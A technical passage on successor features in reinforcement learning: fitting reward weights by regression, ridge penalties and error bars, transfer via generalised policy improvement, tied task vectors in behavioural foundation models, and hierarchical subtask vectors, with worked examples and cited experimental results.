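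An agent that starts with a food weight of zero treats food as neutral, so it walks into food, loses a point, and corrects the weight. If the starting weight is negative but should be positive, the agent may avoid food for a long time, and only an exploratory action will reveal the mistake. In the four-room experiment, the agent took a random action 15% of the time.

Missing food is an extreme case of poor coverage. More often, the data include every feature but sample some situations rarely. If the reward is exactly linear in the features, rare sampling only makes the estimate noisier. If it isn't, the estimated weight depends on coverage as well as on the task, even with unlimited data. Suppose a single feature counts cups of coffee, and the agent gets a reward of 1 whether it collects one cup or two. If every transition in the data has one cup, the estimated weight is 1. If half have two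 cups, it is (1 + 2)/(1 + 4) = 0.6, and if all of them do, it is 0.5.

### Noise, collinear features and rare rewards

Rewards can contain an element of chance. Let σ² be the variance of this noise, N the number of labelled transitions, and the *rank* the number of independent directions in which their features vary. The noise then adds an average squared error of

σ² · rank / N

to the fitted rewards of those transitions. Every independent direction gives the fit one more way to follow the noise, while every extra label dilutes it. With 50 independent features, 100 labels leave an error of half the noise variance, and 10,000 labels leave 0.5% of it.

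When an agent has only as many labels as independent features, the fit reproduces every reward exactly, including the noise. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the weights are right, and they can be far from the true ones. Suppose the true weights for coffee and food are (1, −1), and the agent has visited two cafés. The first provides one coffee and one portion of food, and the second provides one coffee and 0.9 portions. Without noise, the rewards are 0 and 0.1, and the fit recovers (1, −1). An error of 0.1 in the second reward changes the solution to (2, −2) if the reward is too high, or to (0, 0) if it is too low.

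The features in this example are also nearly redundant, or *collinear*, so their joint effect is easy to estimate from the data but their separate effects are not. All three vectors predict the rewards of the two cafés to within 0.1, and the error appears only when the agent finds coffee without food, for which they predict 1, 2 and 0. A typical symptom of collinearity is large weights with opposite signs that change a lot after a few more transitions. Many more labels of the same kind would eventually average out the noise, but a single visit to a place that sells only coffee would improve the estimate more.

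Rare rewards cause a different difficulty. If only 1% of transitions have a non-zero reward and an agent labels 100 transitions at random, the chance that all of them have zero reward is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The fitted vector is then zero, so every action has value zero and the agent has no reason to prefer one over another.

Even when the agent finds some rewards, the zeros dominate the fit. How much this matters depends on the features. The hand-built features in the four-room experiment are zero wherever there is no object or goal, so empty floor has no effect on the weights. With dense learned features, each unrewarded transition affects every weight, a problem that Sparse-TD-JEPA reduces. When Barreto and colleagues learned features from the first 20 tasks, they kept all the transitions with non-zero reward and discarded 75% of the rest. This is harmless if the features can express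 the reward exactly. Otherwise it shifts the weights, as the mix of single and double coffees did. Tu and colleagues warn that when high rewards are scarce, least squares can give low-reward states high scores and high-reward states low ones. They also find that a vector with a larger overall error can retrieve a better policy.

### Ridge penalties and error bars

A common remedy for unstable weights is a *ridge penalty*, which adds λ times the squared length of w to the total squared error. The solution becomes

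w = (Σφφᵀ + λI)⁻¹Σφr

where Σ adds up the labelled transitions and I is the identity matrix. For any positive λ the inverse exists, so the agent gets a definite answer even for a feature it has never met. That answer is zero if the feature never appeared.

The penalty biases the weights towards zero. With λ = 1, the three coffee-and-food transitions give 1.8/(2 + 1) = 0.6 for coffee and −1/(1 + 1) = −0.5 for food. The food weight shrinks by half and the coffee weight by only a third, because the agent has seen coffee twice and food once. This shrinkage can reverse a decision, since the reward for a coffee with food was 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 under the original weights and is 0.1 under the new ones. For the two cafés, a penalty of λ = 0.1 turns the inflated solution (2, −2) into about (0.1, −0.005). This estimate is no longer so sensitive to noise, but it is still far from (1, −1), and its food weight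 is almost zero.

A ridge fit also depends on the units of the features. Measuring food in grams instead of portions makes its reward weight numerically smaller, so the penalty on that weight nearly disappears. Changing the units can therefore alter the inferred reward map, which doesn't happen with ordinary least squares.

The same calculation yields error bars. Rupf and colleagues describe the statistical interpretation. Before seeing any reward, the agent assumes that each weight comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/λ. After seeing the data, its estimate of the vector is again a normal distribution, with covariance V⁻¹, where

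V = λI + Σφφᵀ/σ²

The square roots of the diagonal entries of V⁻¹ are the standard errors of the weights. The table compares this method (with λ = 1 and σ = 0.1) to the others on the coffee-and-food data.

| Method | All three transitions | Food never picked up |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | (0.9, −1) | (0.9, any number) |
| Online, one pass from (0, 0), α = 0.5 | (0.65, −0.5) | (0.65, 0) |
| Ridge, λ = 1 | (0.6, −0.5) | (0.6, 0) |
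| Normal distribution, σ = 0.1 | (0.90 ± 0.07, −0.99 ± 0.10) | (0.90 ± 0.07, 0 ± 1) |

In the last column, the error bar of ±1 shows that the zero for food is only the starting assumption. If the agent had tried food once and received no reward, the estimate would be 0 ± 0.1.

Separate error bars can still mislead when features are collinear. In the two cafés, each weight is very uncertain, but their sum is well known. An error bar on the predicted reward of a state, √(φᵀV⁻¹φ), accounts for this, so a reader can draw one map of the inferred reward and another of its uncertainty. Neither kind of error bar covers a reward that the features can't express. With enough data, the weight for a mixture of single and double coffees would be estimated as 0.6 with an error bar close to zero, even though no fixed reward per cup describes that task.

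### The four-room agent

The four-room agent of Barreto and colleagues used the online update. It had hand-built features for the three classes of object and a fourth feature for the goal, which was always worth 1. Whenever the task changed, the agent received a signal and reset the weights to small random values. Barreto and colleagues suggest that an agent could do without the signal by monitoring its prediction error, since a sudden rise would indicate a new task.

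In the three randomly chosen tasks that were examined, the agent had a good approximation of the reward function after only 200 of the 20,000 transitions. The regression was about as easy as it could be, because there were four features, each for a different kind of contact, and the rewards contained no noise.

One experiment switched off GPI, so that the agent no longer chose among its stored policies, to test how much of its advantage came from fitting the weights quickly. The agent still outperformed the rival method at first, but the rival eventually caught up, whereas the full agent stayed ahead. The weights gave the agent a fast start on each task, but most of the lasting benefit came from having several policies to apply them to.

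They also made the regression harder. In one version they added 15 objects from six new classes that never gave any reward, which raised the number of features from four to ten. In another they added random noise to every feature at every step. Both changes lowered the agent's return, but gradually, and their effects were roughly additive.

Noise in the features, unlike noise in the rewards, doesn't average out of the weight estimates. Suppose a feature is 1 in 1% of transitions and 0 otherwise, with added noise of standard deviation 0.1. The noise doubles the average of the squared feature from 0.01 to 0.02 but leaves its average product with the reward unchanged, so the least-squares weight falls to half its correct value however many labels the agent collects. The weights of rarer features shrink more, so the ratios between weights are also distorted.

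### Regression after pre-training without rewards

For Atari games, where an agent sees only the pixels on the screen, nobody had a list of suitable features. *Fast Task Inference with Variational Intrinsic Successor Features* (Hansen, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) introduced VISR, an agent that learns its own features. Every 40 steps during pre-training, VISR draws a random five-dimensional unit vector w and follows the policy for that vector. It trains φ so that φ(s) points in the direction of w in the states it visits. The policy receives φ(s)·w as its reward, which leads it to states from which one could guess w. The features end up describing the aspects of the game that the agent can control.

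VISR played for 250 million steps in this way without access to the score. It then played up to 50 episodes or 100,000 steps with rewards, using a random vector for each episode, and fitted w to all the rewards by least squares. It continued playing with this fitted vector, without further training.

Hansen and colleagues compared the fit with the simpler method of keeping whichever random vector had earned the highest return. In the scores below, 0 is random play and 100 is human play.

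| Agent, 57 Atari games | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| VISR, least-squares vector | 109.16 | 8.99 |
| VISR, best of the random vectors | 63.57 | 3.45 |
| Random features, least-squares vector | 40.01 | 3.60 |

Regression outperformed the search in 41 games and tied with it in one, although the data came from a procedure designed for the search. This makes sense because the search can only return a vector that the agent has tried, and it scores each one by a single reward total. Regression uses the reward at every step and can return a vector that no episode used.

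These scores are now of historical interest, and the gap between mean and median shows how uneven they were. VISR reached human level in 12 games, and a few very high scores raised the mean, but in half the games it got less than a tenth of the way from random to human play. A low score could come from a poor fit or from a lack of good policies, and the totals don't separate the two. Hansen and colleagues note that game rewards aren't guaranteed to be linear in the learned features. They also clipped the rewards, a standard step that reduces large ones to a fixed limit, so the fitted vector can't reflect the difference between a reward just above the limit and a much larger one.

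They tried vectors with 2 to 50 dimensions before choosing five, and they suspect the best number depends on how much data is available for the regression. This fits the formula σ²·rank/N, since more features can express more tasks but require more labels.

VISR explores little, which limits the features it can learn and the rewards it can find. *APS* (active pretraining with successor features; Liu and Abbeel, 2021) adds a novelty bonus to the pre-training reward φ(s)·w. The bonus grows with the distance between the new state's features and those of its nearest neighbours among earlier states. Liu and Abbeel illustrate VISR's limited exploration with small grid worlds in which an agent has to fetch keys to open passages. With two keys and two passages, VISR did much worse than an agent trained only to explore. An agent that never reaches the keys receives only zero rewards, and no regression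 method can infer the task from those.

On Atari, APS used 40,000 steps or ten episodes for the regression and then trained for another 60,000 steps with the fitted vector. Its main results therefore reflect both the regression and the extra training. Liu and Abbeel also report scores without the extra training for the 26 games that an earlier study had found easiest.

| Agent, 26 Atari games | Mean | Median |
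|---|---|---|
| APS with further training | 99.04 | 58.80 |
| APS, regression only | 81.41 | 49.18 |
| VISR with further training | 68.95 | 31.87 |

APS with further training exceeded the human score in 15 of the full set of 57 games. Regression contributed most of the result on the smaller set, and even without further training, APS did better than VISR with further training.

During pre-training, APS adjusts ψ·w to predict the whole reward, including the novelty bonus, even though the bonus is not a weighted sum of the features. The agent's value estimates therefore include some expected novelty, which a reader of w can't see because w has no entry for it.

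Han and Wu (2022), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Successor Feature Based Context*, train a network to output approximate reward weights from transitions, rather than solving a regression for each new task. The training loss includes the squared error between φ·w and the reward, and a term that pushes the weights of different training tasks apart so that a later network can distinguish the tasks. The output is therefore a compromise between predicting the reward and labelling the task, and two tasks with similar rewards may get vectors that are further apart than the rewards justify.

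### Choosing which states to label

VISR and APS collect their labels with random vectors. Rupf and colleagues' method, OpTI-BFM, uses the error bars to collect them more efficiently. It is designed for a behavioural foundation model that has finished pre-training and has to discover its task while acting. They point out that the usual procedure requires a large set of states with known rewards. Such a set is easy to get in a simulator, but the original training data may be proprietary, and judging from an image whether a robot has succeeded can take a lot of work.

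OpTI-BFM starts with no knowledge of the task. At each step it updates a ridge estimate ŵ and the matrix V from all the rewards so far. These define a *confidence set*, an ellipsoid around ŵ that contains the true vector with high probability. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions that the agent has tested and wide in the others. For each candidate task vector z, the agent then calculates the highest value that its policy could have under any reward vector in the set:

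ψ(s,z)·ŵ + β√(ψ(s,z)ᵀV⁻¹ψ(s,z))

The first term is the expected value, and the second is an uncertainty bonus whose size β controls. The agent follows for one step the policy with the highest total, observes the reward, and repeats the calculation. In practice, it compares 128 candidates drawn at random from the confidence set.

Suppose the coffee-and-food agent has bought two coffees and never tried food, so its weights are 0.90 ± 0.07 for coffee and 0 ± 1 for food. It can now get either one coffee or one portion of food. With β = 1, coffee scores 0.97 and food scores 1, so it tries the food. After a reward of −1, the food weight becomes −0.99 ± 0.10 and its score falls to −0.89. The agent then goes back to coffee, having learned in one step that food is worse, which it could not have learned by buying more coffee.

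Rupf and colleagues analyse a version of the method that picks a new vector only at the start of each episode. They prove that its total shortfall from the best policy after n episodes grows roughly as d√n, where d is the number of features. The average shortfall per episode therefore falls towards zero, but more slowly when there are more features. The proof assumes exact forecasts, a reward that is linear in the features apart from random noise, and a perfect search over candidates. Some of these assumptions did not hold in tests on simulated bodies from the DeepMind Control Suite, but the method still identified the task within a handful of episodes. It eventually matched or surpassed the standard procedure, which used far more labelled data. A variant gives less weight to old observations so that the vector can follow a reward that changes over time.

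Anyone inspecting such an agent early on has to know which vector to look at. The agent's best estimate of the task is ŵ, but it acts on z, which it chose partly because acting on z might turn out well. In the example, the agent heads for the food while its estimate of the food weight is zero.

### Rewards that are not linear in the features

More labels don't help if no weighted sum of the features equals the reward. Reinke and Alameda-Pineda (2021) studied this case in *Successor Feature Representations*, using a modified four-room environment in which each object was orange or blue and either a box or a triangle. The features recorded the object's colour, its shape and whether the agent had reached the goal. In half of the comparison, each combination of colour and shape had its own random reward. If an orange box is worth 0.23 and a blue box 0.76, for example, a weight vector that matches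 both must also make a blue triangle worth 0.53 more than an orange one, whatever the actual rewards are.

Their alternative keeps a more detailed forecast. The agent learns how often each possible feature vector will occur under a policy, discounting later occurrences as usual. It multiplies each frequency by the reward for that feature vector and adds up the results. The reward can then be any function of the features. When the features are discrete, this is equivalent to giving every combination its own feature and weight, so "blue triangle" would have a separate entry in the vector.

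Reinke and Alameda-Pineda generated tasks with rewards that were nonlinear to different degrees and measured the mean absolute error of the best linear fit. At an error of 0.125, ordinary successor features performed about as well as the new method, but at 1.625 they earned less than half as much reward. The decline was steady enough that the fitting error, if measured, could warn of poor performance.

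In the second test, a simulated car drove around a plane with three markers, and the features were its distances to them. The reward was highest at one or two preferred distances from each marker. A linear reward can only favour being as near as possible or as far as possible, so no weight vector could represent a preference for a moderate distance. Over 40 tasks, the linear successor-feature agent did worse than ordinary Q-learning, which reuses nothing from earlier tasks, so having a misleading vector was worse than having none.

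Learning the features from data can in principle remove the problem, because the features can capture any non-linearity. In the object environment, agents with four learned features did reasonably well, but in the driving tasks they too did worse than Q-learning. The more detailed forecast requires dividing continuous features into bins, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features. In the driving tasks, Reinke and Alameda-Pineda could avoid this growth because the reward was a sum of separate terms for the three markers.

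They also quote a bound on the loss from approximating the reward linearly. Let δ be the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the true reward and its closest linear approximation. This difference can widen the gap between the agent's values and the best possible ones by up to 2δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.1, the agent can lose up to 4 units of return. The bound describes the worst case, in which the errors accumulate along the agent's path. An error in a state that no good policy visits may not reduce the return at all.

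### Which features suit the fit

If an agent has to choose its features before it knows the task, it would seem natural to choose those that give the smallest fitting error on a wide range of rewards. Ollivier shows that this criterion fails. For rewards drawn at random, either with independent normal values for every state and action or with a single random goal, the average squared error depends only on the number of independent features. In an environment with 1,000 combinations of state and action, any 50 independent features leave 95% of the average squared reward unexplained. (Ollivier states the result for the error in the Bellman equation, but for a forecast ψ·w that error is exactly φ·w − r, the error of the reward fit.)

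Agents' returns do depend on the features. Ollivier therefore asks which features give the highest expected return, and adds a third family of tasks, with rewards of random size and sign scattered over random states. For all three families, the best features are the reward functions that create the largest differences in value between the actions available in a state, relative to their own overall size. A feature is not worth using for a part of the reward that doesn't affect the choice of action, such as a constant reward, which the agent collects whatever it does.

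In deterministic environments with γ close to 1, these features vary slowly across the environment. They can represent that one end of a building is better than the other, but not that one tile is better than the next. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, and the best features capture fine local differences. The agent's time horizon thus affects which details of a task its weight vector should contain.

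This helps explain why Laplacian eigenfunctions and the forward-backward representation did better in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* than features from autoencoders, inverse-dynamics models or APS. Both are close to Ollivier's solution but not identical to it. The Laplacian version would match it if every transition were as likely in reverse, but a moving body usually can't reverse its velocity in a single step.

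The theory assumes that the agent's policies stay near a reference policy, such as the one that collected the training data, and it leaves out errors that grow as the policies move away from it. Ollivier also gives no algorithm for learning the optimal features.

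## The vector as evaluator and the vector as policy selector

A vector can affect a successor-feature agent's actions in two places. The reward weights w turn each forecast into a value, so they act as an evaluator. But every forecast assumes a policy, and a vector z can select which policy that is. In many agents one vector does both jobs. Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, separate them by writing the value as

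Q(s,a,w,z) = ψ(s,a,z)·w

where ψ(s,a,z) forecasts the features that follow if the agent takes action a and then keeps to policy z.

Borsa and colleagues name each policy after a set of reward weights for which it is optimal. The vector z = (1, 0) therefore stands for a policy that is optimal when coffee is rewarded and food has no value. If the current task penalizes food, w might be (1, −1), and the agent can still calculate how well the coffee-seeking policy would do. These names don't cover every policy. Any deterministic policy is optimal for some reward, such as one that deducts a point for each action the policy wouldn't take, but that reward may not be a weighted sum of the features.

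### Choosing an action

At every step, the agent makes its choice as follows:

1. It takes a set C of candidate vectors z, either from a fixed list or by drawing them at random.
2. For each candidate and each action, a neural network outputs the forecast ψ(s,a,z).
3. The agent multiplies each forecast by w.
4. It takes the action with the highest product, whichever candidate that product came from.

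The agent chooses the action argmaxₐ max_{z∈C} ψ(s,a,z)·w. This is GPI, except that a single network can produce forecasts for any number of policies. *Stacked Universal Successor Feature Approximators for Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same procedure in training, drawing alternatives to w at each time step but scoring all of them with the true w.

Borsa and colleagues' agent computes its scores by multiplying its forecasts by w, a final step with no learned parameters. The rule that trains the forecasts depends on z but not on w. The training tasks affect the forecasts only through the transitions that the agent collects and the policies z that it samples for training. Changing w therefore changes the scores but not the forecasts.

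### Changing one vector at a time

A vector can match an agent's behaviour without controlling it. For example, an engineer could fit weights to the rewards that an agent receives and show them on a screen. Those weights might describe the agent's task perfectly, but overwriting them would not change what the agent does. To test whether a vector controls behaviour, one has to overwrite it inside the agent, keep everything else fixed, and check whether the actions change as the new vector predicts.

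When z and w are separate, two such interventions are possible. Suppose an agent at a junction can go left or right, and has one policy that seeks coffee and another that seeks food.

| Policy | Action | Forecast (coffee, food) | Value for w = (1, 1) | Value for w = (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seek coffee, z = (1, 0) | Left | (3, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Seek coffee, z = (1, 0) | Right | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
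| Seek food, z = (0, 1) | Left | (2, 5) | 7 | −3 |
| Seek food, z = (0, 1) | Right | (0, 4) | 4 | −4 |

With the coffee-seeking policy and w = (1, 1), the agent goes left. If only w changes, to (1, −1), the agent goes right, because the left-hand street has two portions of food on it. If w stays at (1, −1) and z changes from coffee-seeking to food-seeking, the agent goes left again, because it expects to collect a lot of food either way and the left-hand street at least has some coffee.

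An intervention can also leave the action unchanged. With w = (1, 1), both policies favour going left, so swapping them has no visible effect at this junction, even though the expected value rises from 5 to 7. A negative result in one state is therefore weak evidence, and the test should cover many states, preferably ones where the new vector should change the action.

When both policies are candidates, the agent goes left for w = (1, 1) and right for w = (1, −1), as a reader of w would expect. Without the coffee-seeking policy, it goes left in both cases. The weights are still correct and the agent still uses them, but someone who knew only w would wrongly predict a right turn for w = (1, −1).

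### The coffee-and-food grid

In the DeepMind article that introduced the commuter, Barreto and colleagues describe an experiment that in effect changes only w. An agent moves around a 10 × 10 grid containing ten objects, each either coffee or food. When the agent picks one up, it receives the reward for that type and another object appears at a random place. The agent learned two policies, one that seeks coffee and one that seeks food. Barreto and colleagues then kept both policies and changed the weights.

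When coffee had a positive weight and food a negative one, the agent collected coffee and avoided food, although it had never trained to avoid anything. Neither of its two policies includes this behaviour, but their forecasts give the agent enough information to produce it. Suppose a portion of food lies between the agent and a cup of coffee. Stepping forward and then seeking coffee might have a forecast of (5, 2), and stepping aside first might have (4.8, 1). With w = (1, 0), stepping forward scores higher, 5 to 4.8. With w = (1, −1), stepping aside scores higher, 3.8 to 3. The agent repeats this comparison in every cell, so it can walk around one portion of food after another.

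The result shows that w controls the agent's actions and that its sign has the expected effect. But the behaviour isn't optimal. Q-learning, which learned the same task from scratch, did much worse at first but eventually overtook the agent. The agent makes each forecast as if it will return to plain coffee-seeking or food-seeking after the next step, so it can sidestep food but can't plan a whole route that avoids it.

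Borsa and colleagues obtained a similar result from images, in the three-dimensional room with TVs, balls, hats and balloons. They trained an agent on four tasks, each rewarding one type of object, then froze the network and gave it new reward weights, some of them negative. The agent did quite well on the new tasks without further learning, although it had never received a negative reward in training.

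### New weights with old policies

With new weights, the agent can use only the policies it already has. For example, the commuter knows one route past café A and another past café B, but would do best to visit both. GPI can switch routes at café A only if the commuter already knows a route from there to café B.

Borsa and colleagues construct a case where the limit is easy to calculate. A traveller arrives in a city and knows the best place for coffee, with features (1, 0), and the best place for food, with features (0, 1). Spending time on research costs 0.05 of each feature and reveals five places that offer a mixture. If the traveller wants both equally, with w = (0.71, 0.71), the options have these values:

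| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Go straight to the coffee place | 0.71 |
| Research, then go to the coffee place | 0.64 |
| Research, then go to the most balanced place | 0.93 |

The third plan is the best, but an agent with only the coffee and food policies never finds it. Each policy goes to its usual place even after the research, so the agent predicts that research will only reduce its reward. It therefore chooses badly even though its weights are right and its forecasts are exact. Borsa and colleagues' agent also had only these two training tasks, but during training it learned forecasts for policies with randomly drawn z. With five random candidates to choose from, it soon came close to the best possible result.

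Barreto and colleagues had already proved a general bound on this kind of loss. Suppose the agent has an optimal policy for each of several training vectors wⱼ, its value estimates are off by at most ε, and no feature vector is longer than φ_max. If it uses GPI on a new task w, its value falls short of the best possible one by at most

(2 / (1 − γ)) · (φ_max · minⱼ ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε)

The minimum is the distance from w to the nearest training vector. The bound formalises the idea that an agent should do well on a task if it has solved a similar one before.

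The guarantee is often weak. With γ = 0.9, φ_max = 1 and exact forecasts, the loss is at most 20 times the distance. For a w of length 1, all values lie between −10 and 10, so any policy satisfies a bound of 20 or more. If the training vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the task of seeking coffee and avoiding food, w = (0.71, −0.71), is 0.77 away from the nearer one. The agent could then lose up to 15.3 without contradicting the theorem. The layout of the problem therefore explains the grid agent's success on this sort of task better than the bound does. Distance is also an imperfect measure of how much two tasks differ, because doubling w can move it far from its training vector without changing which policy is optimal.

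Barreto and colleagues suggest two uses for the bound. An agent with limited memory could store a new policy only if its vector is far enough from the vectors of the policies it already has. A designer could also spread training vectors across the task space so that every task is close to one of them. With two features and the numbers above, 63 evenly spaced policies would keep the loss below 1 for every w of length 1. The number of policies needed grows exponentially with the number of features, which is a good reason to train one network that takes z as an input.

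Such a network can set z = w and reduce the distance to zero, but its forecast for a policy it has hardly trained on may be poor. Borsa and colleagues show this trade-off in an extended bound that contains the smallest distance from w to any candidate and the largest forecast error among the candidates. Adding a candidate can never increase that distance or reduce that error.

The trade-off appeared in the three-dimensional room. When the candidates were the four training vectors plus w itself, the agent sometimes did worse than with the four training vectors alone, especially on tasks with negative rewards. Borsa and colleagues think forecast errors are a likely cause. GPI is vulnerable to such errors because one candidate with an inflated forecast is enough to decide the action. During training, they had drawn z from a normal distribution centred on the training task, with a variance of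 0.1. When they raised the variance to 0.5, the network learned about a wider range of policies from the same training tasks, and the agent that used only z = w improved considerably and almost matched the one that used the training vectors.

### One vector in both places

Behavioural foundation models *tie* the two vectors by always setting z = w. As *Robust Successor Features* (2026) notes, this turns the agent into a universal value function, which takes a task as input and gives the value of acting optimally on it. Tying makes the agent simpler to use because one regression supplies both the weights and the policy, and there are no candidates to compare.

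It also makes training easier, because only the product ψ·z has to be accurate. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* reports that training only this product improved performance. The individual forecasts may then be wrong, so the agent can no longer evaluate one policy with another task's weights. Every value in the junction table came from evaluating a policy with a w other than its own, so none of them would be reliable in an agent trained this way. The forward-backward representation is a partial exception, because it has to train the full forecast to learn its features, and it adds a loss that focuses on the case z = w.

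Tying also limits what an intervention can show. If someone overwrites the vector and the agent behaves differently, the vector controls the behaviour, but the test can't separate its effect as an evaluator from its effect as a policy selector. In robots, the evaluator may not be active. A robot's actions are continuous, so it can't score each of them, and the same paper trains a separate policy network π(s,z) to approximate the best choice. After training, the agent passes z to this network and doesn't need to compute ψ·z. Overwriting the weights in the evaluator would then have no effect, although they shaped the policy during training, so an intervention has to change the z that enters the policy network.

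The policy network may have other inputs besides z. *P-BFM* (2026), a controller for humanoid robots, infers z from a reward and passes it to a network that also receives information about the terrain. The vector specifies what the robot should do, and the network adapts the movement to the ground. A fair test of z therefore has to compare two vectors on the same terrain.

*Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* rescales every task vector to length √d, so ψ·z no longer gives the value in the task's own units. Because z also selects the policy, the vector that best fits the reward function may not be the one whose policy earns the most reward.

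Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, identify a deeper difficulty with tying in the forward-backward representation. The forecast depends on the policy, and the policy is whatever maximises the forecast times z. Each therefore changes as the other is learned, and training is not guaranteed to converge. They propose a simple check. Multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it leaves the best policy unchanged, so the forecast should also stay the same. If it doesn't, the network has not learned the correct forecast.

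One-step FB, an alternative to the original method, removes z from the forecast. The network predicts what follows under one fixed policy, the one that collected the data, and the agent uses z only to score that prediction. It then chooses actions that score better than the fixed policy's. This is only one step of policy improvement, so the resulting policy may not be optimal even with exact forecasts. In small test problems the errors were 100,000 times smaller than with the original method, and across ten sets of control tasks the average performance without further training was 24% higher. These results suggest that an easier forecast can be more useful than a forecast for the right policy, at least while the latter is so hard to learn.

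### Which vectors the agent trains on

A tied agent can act on any vector, but it acts well only on those that resemble its training vectors. Bendib and colleagues replaced uniformly random training vectors with vectors computed from stretches of recorded trajectories. They trained the features and froze them before training the policies, so the two versions differ only in the vectors used to train the policies. The inferred vector therefore defines the same reward in both versions, and any difference in performance comes from the policies it selects.

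The agent didn't train on these vectors directly. Bendib and colleagues fitted a mixture of normal distributions to them, and the agent drew its training vectors from this mixture. The new method did better in 13 of 15 comparisons and about equally well in the other two. One experiment on three simulated bodies compared several sources of training vectors:

| Source of the training vectors | Cheetah | Walker | Quadruped |
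|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform draws from the sphere | 464 ± 60 | 560 ± 42 | 634 ± 124 |
| Whole trajectories | 482 ± 37 | 488 ± 11 | 421 ± 30 |
| Stretches of trajectories | 512 ± 24 | 579 ± 25 | 678 ± 43 |
| Mixture fitted to the stretches | 579 ± 25 | 611 ± 23 | 704 ± 64 |

Vectors from whole trajectories did worse than random vectors on two of the three bodies, so using real data is not enough by itself. A whole trajectory mixes many behaviours. The four-legged robot rarely recovers from a fall, so most of its trajectories consist mainly of lying on the ground, and an agent that trains on them practises the wrong behaviour. The fitted mixture did better than the stretches themselves, probably because it also produces vectors between those of recorded behaviours.

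The gap widened as the number of features grew. With uniform vectors, performance on Cheetah and Walker dropped to near failure at 750 and 1,000 dimensions, while the new method remained fairly stable. Mixing some uniform vectors back in generally made the results worse.

The test tasks were walking, running, standing, jumping and flipping. The data are likely to contain these movements in some form, which favours the new method. Bendib and colleagues acknowledge that the method may neglect behaviours that are feasible but rare in the data. If an operator asks for one of those, the regression can still return an accurate vector, but the agent may have no good policy for it.

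### Vectors that name a subtask

A single vector is also a poor description of a task with several steps in a fixed order. *Latent Jacobian Steer* (2026) gives this as one reason a reward-inferred vector could not make a pretrained humanoid robot perform the test tasks. The other reason is that the controller's features describe only the robot's own body, so no weights on them can express a reward for moving a cube or opening a door.

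A *hierarchical* agent can change its vector during an episode. Stojanovic and Proutiere (2026), in *Switching Successor Measures for Hierarchical Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning*, use two policies. The task vector, inferred from the reward, stays the same throughout. At every step, a high-level policy takes the state and the task vector and outputs a subtask vector, which represents a place to go next. A low-level policy then chooses the action using only the state and the subtask vector.

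To train the high-level policy, one needs to know how good it would be to head for a subgoal g and then switch to the main policy on arrival. The obvious way would be to learn a new forecast for every such combination. Stojanovic and Proutiere prove that the successor measure, the discounted distribution of future states under a policy, already contains the answer. Let V be the value of the main policy and V_g the value of heading for g and never switching. The value of switching at g is then

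V_g(s) + D · (V(g) − V_g(g))

where D is the expected discounted number of visits to g from the current state s, divided by the same number starting from g itself, in both cases under the policy that heads for g. If the journey takes exactly k steps, D equals γᵏ. The formula starts with the value of never switching, removes what would have followed the arrival at g, and puts the main policy's value in its place.

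Suppose g is two steps away and γ = 0.9, so D = 0.81. If V_g(s) = 3, V_g(g) = 2 and V(g) = 10, switching at g is worth 3 + 0.81 × 8 = 9.48. If the main policy is worth 6 from the current state, heading for g first gains 3.48. In practice, the part of this value that comes from rewards on the way to g was hard for the agent to learn, so Stojanovic and Proutiere dropped one term from the formula when they trained the high-level policy.

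In a hierarchical agent, the vector that enters the low-level policy describes only the current subtask. On the way to a distant goal, it may stand for the next corner of a maze, so reading it as the agent's final aim would be a mistake. If someone overwrites the subtask vector once, the high-level policy replaces it at the next step. A lasting change requires holding the subtask vector fixed or changing the task vector.

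Stojanovic and Proutiere tested the method on an ant-like robot that has to reach goals in four mazes. They also added a high-level policy to a standard forward-backward agent. The table gives the percentage of successful episodes.

| Maze | New method, with subtasks | New method, without | Standard agent, with subtasks | Standard agent, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 87 | 70 | 50 | 47 |
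| Large | 66 | 37 | 20 | 21 |
| Teleport | 40 | 29 | 13 | 25 |
| Giant | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Subtask vectors clearly helped the new method in three of the mazes, but they did little for the standard agent and may have harmed it in one. To find out why, Stojanovic and Proutiere paired the standard agent's high-level policy with the new method's low-level policy. The success rate rose by 30% in the medium maze, 90% in the large one and 74% in the one with teleporters. The standard agent had been choosing useful subtasks, but its low-level policy could not carry them out.

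## Why the best fit to the reward may not give the best behaviour

Least squares minimises the error in the predicted rewards, but the ranking of the states can matter more than the size of the errors when the agent decides where to go. The weights that fit the rewards best can rank the states wrongly even when the agent has seen every state and the rewards contain no noise.

Suppose an agent has one feature, which counts cups of coffee, and can go to one of two places and stay there. At G it has one cup and earns a reward of 1 per step. At N it has two cups and earns 0. Least squares gives a weight of (1·1 + 2·0)/(1² + 2²) = 0.2. The table compares this weight with −0.2.

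| Weight | Score of G (reward 1) | Score of N (reward 0) | Total squared error | The agent goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.80 | N |
| −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.4 | 1.60 | G |

The weight of −0.2 has twice the squared error of the least-squares weight, and even a weight of zero would fit better, with an error of 1. Yet −0.2 sends the agent to G, where it earns the full reward, while the least-squares weight sends it to N. A reader who inferred the task from −0.2 would wrongly conclude that coffee reduces the agent's reward. The least-squares weight is also misleading, because it implies that two cups are better than one. No weight can match both rewards, so whoever sets the weight has to choose between the closer fit and the better behaviour.

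### Errors in reward and errors in visits

Tu and colleagues prove a bound that explains how the worse fit can do better. Let r be the true reward and r̂(s) = φ(s)·z the reward that the vector assigns to each state. Each of the two has its own optimal policy. The bound uses two quantities:

- Δr is the largest difference between r̂ and r in any state.
- ΔM is the difference between the two policies' successor measures. For each state, take the gap between their expected discounted visits, ignore its sign, and add up the gaps.

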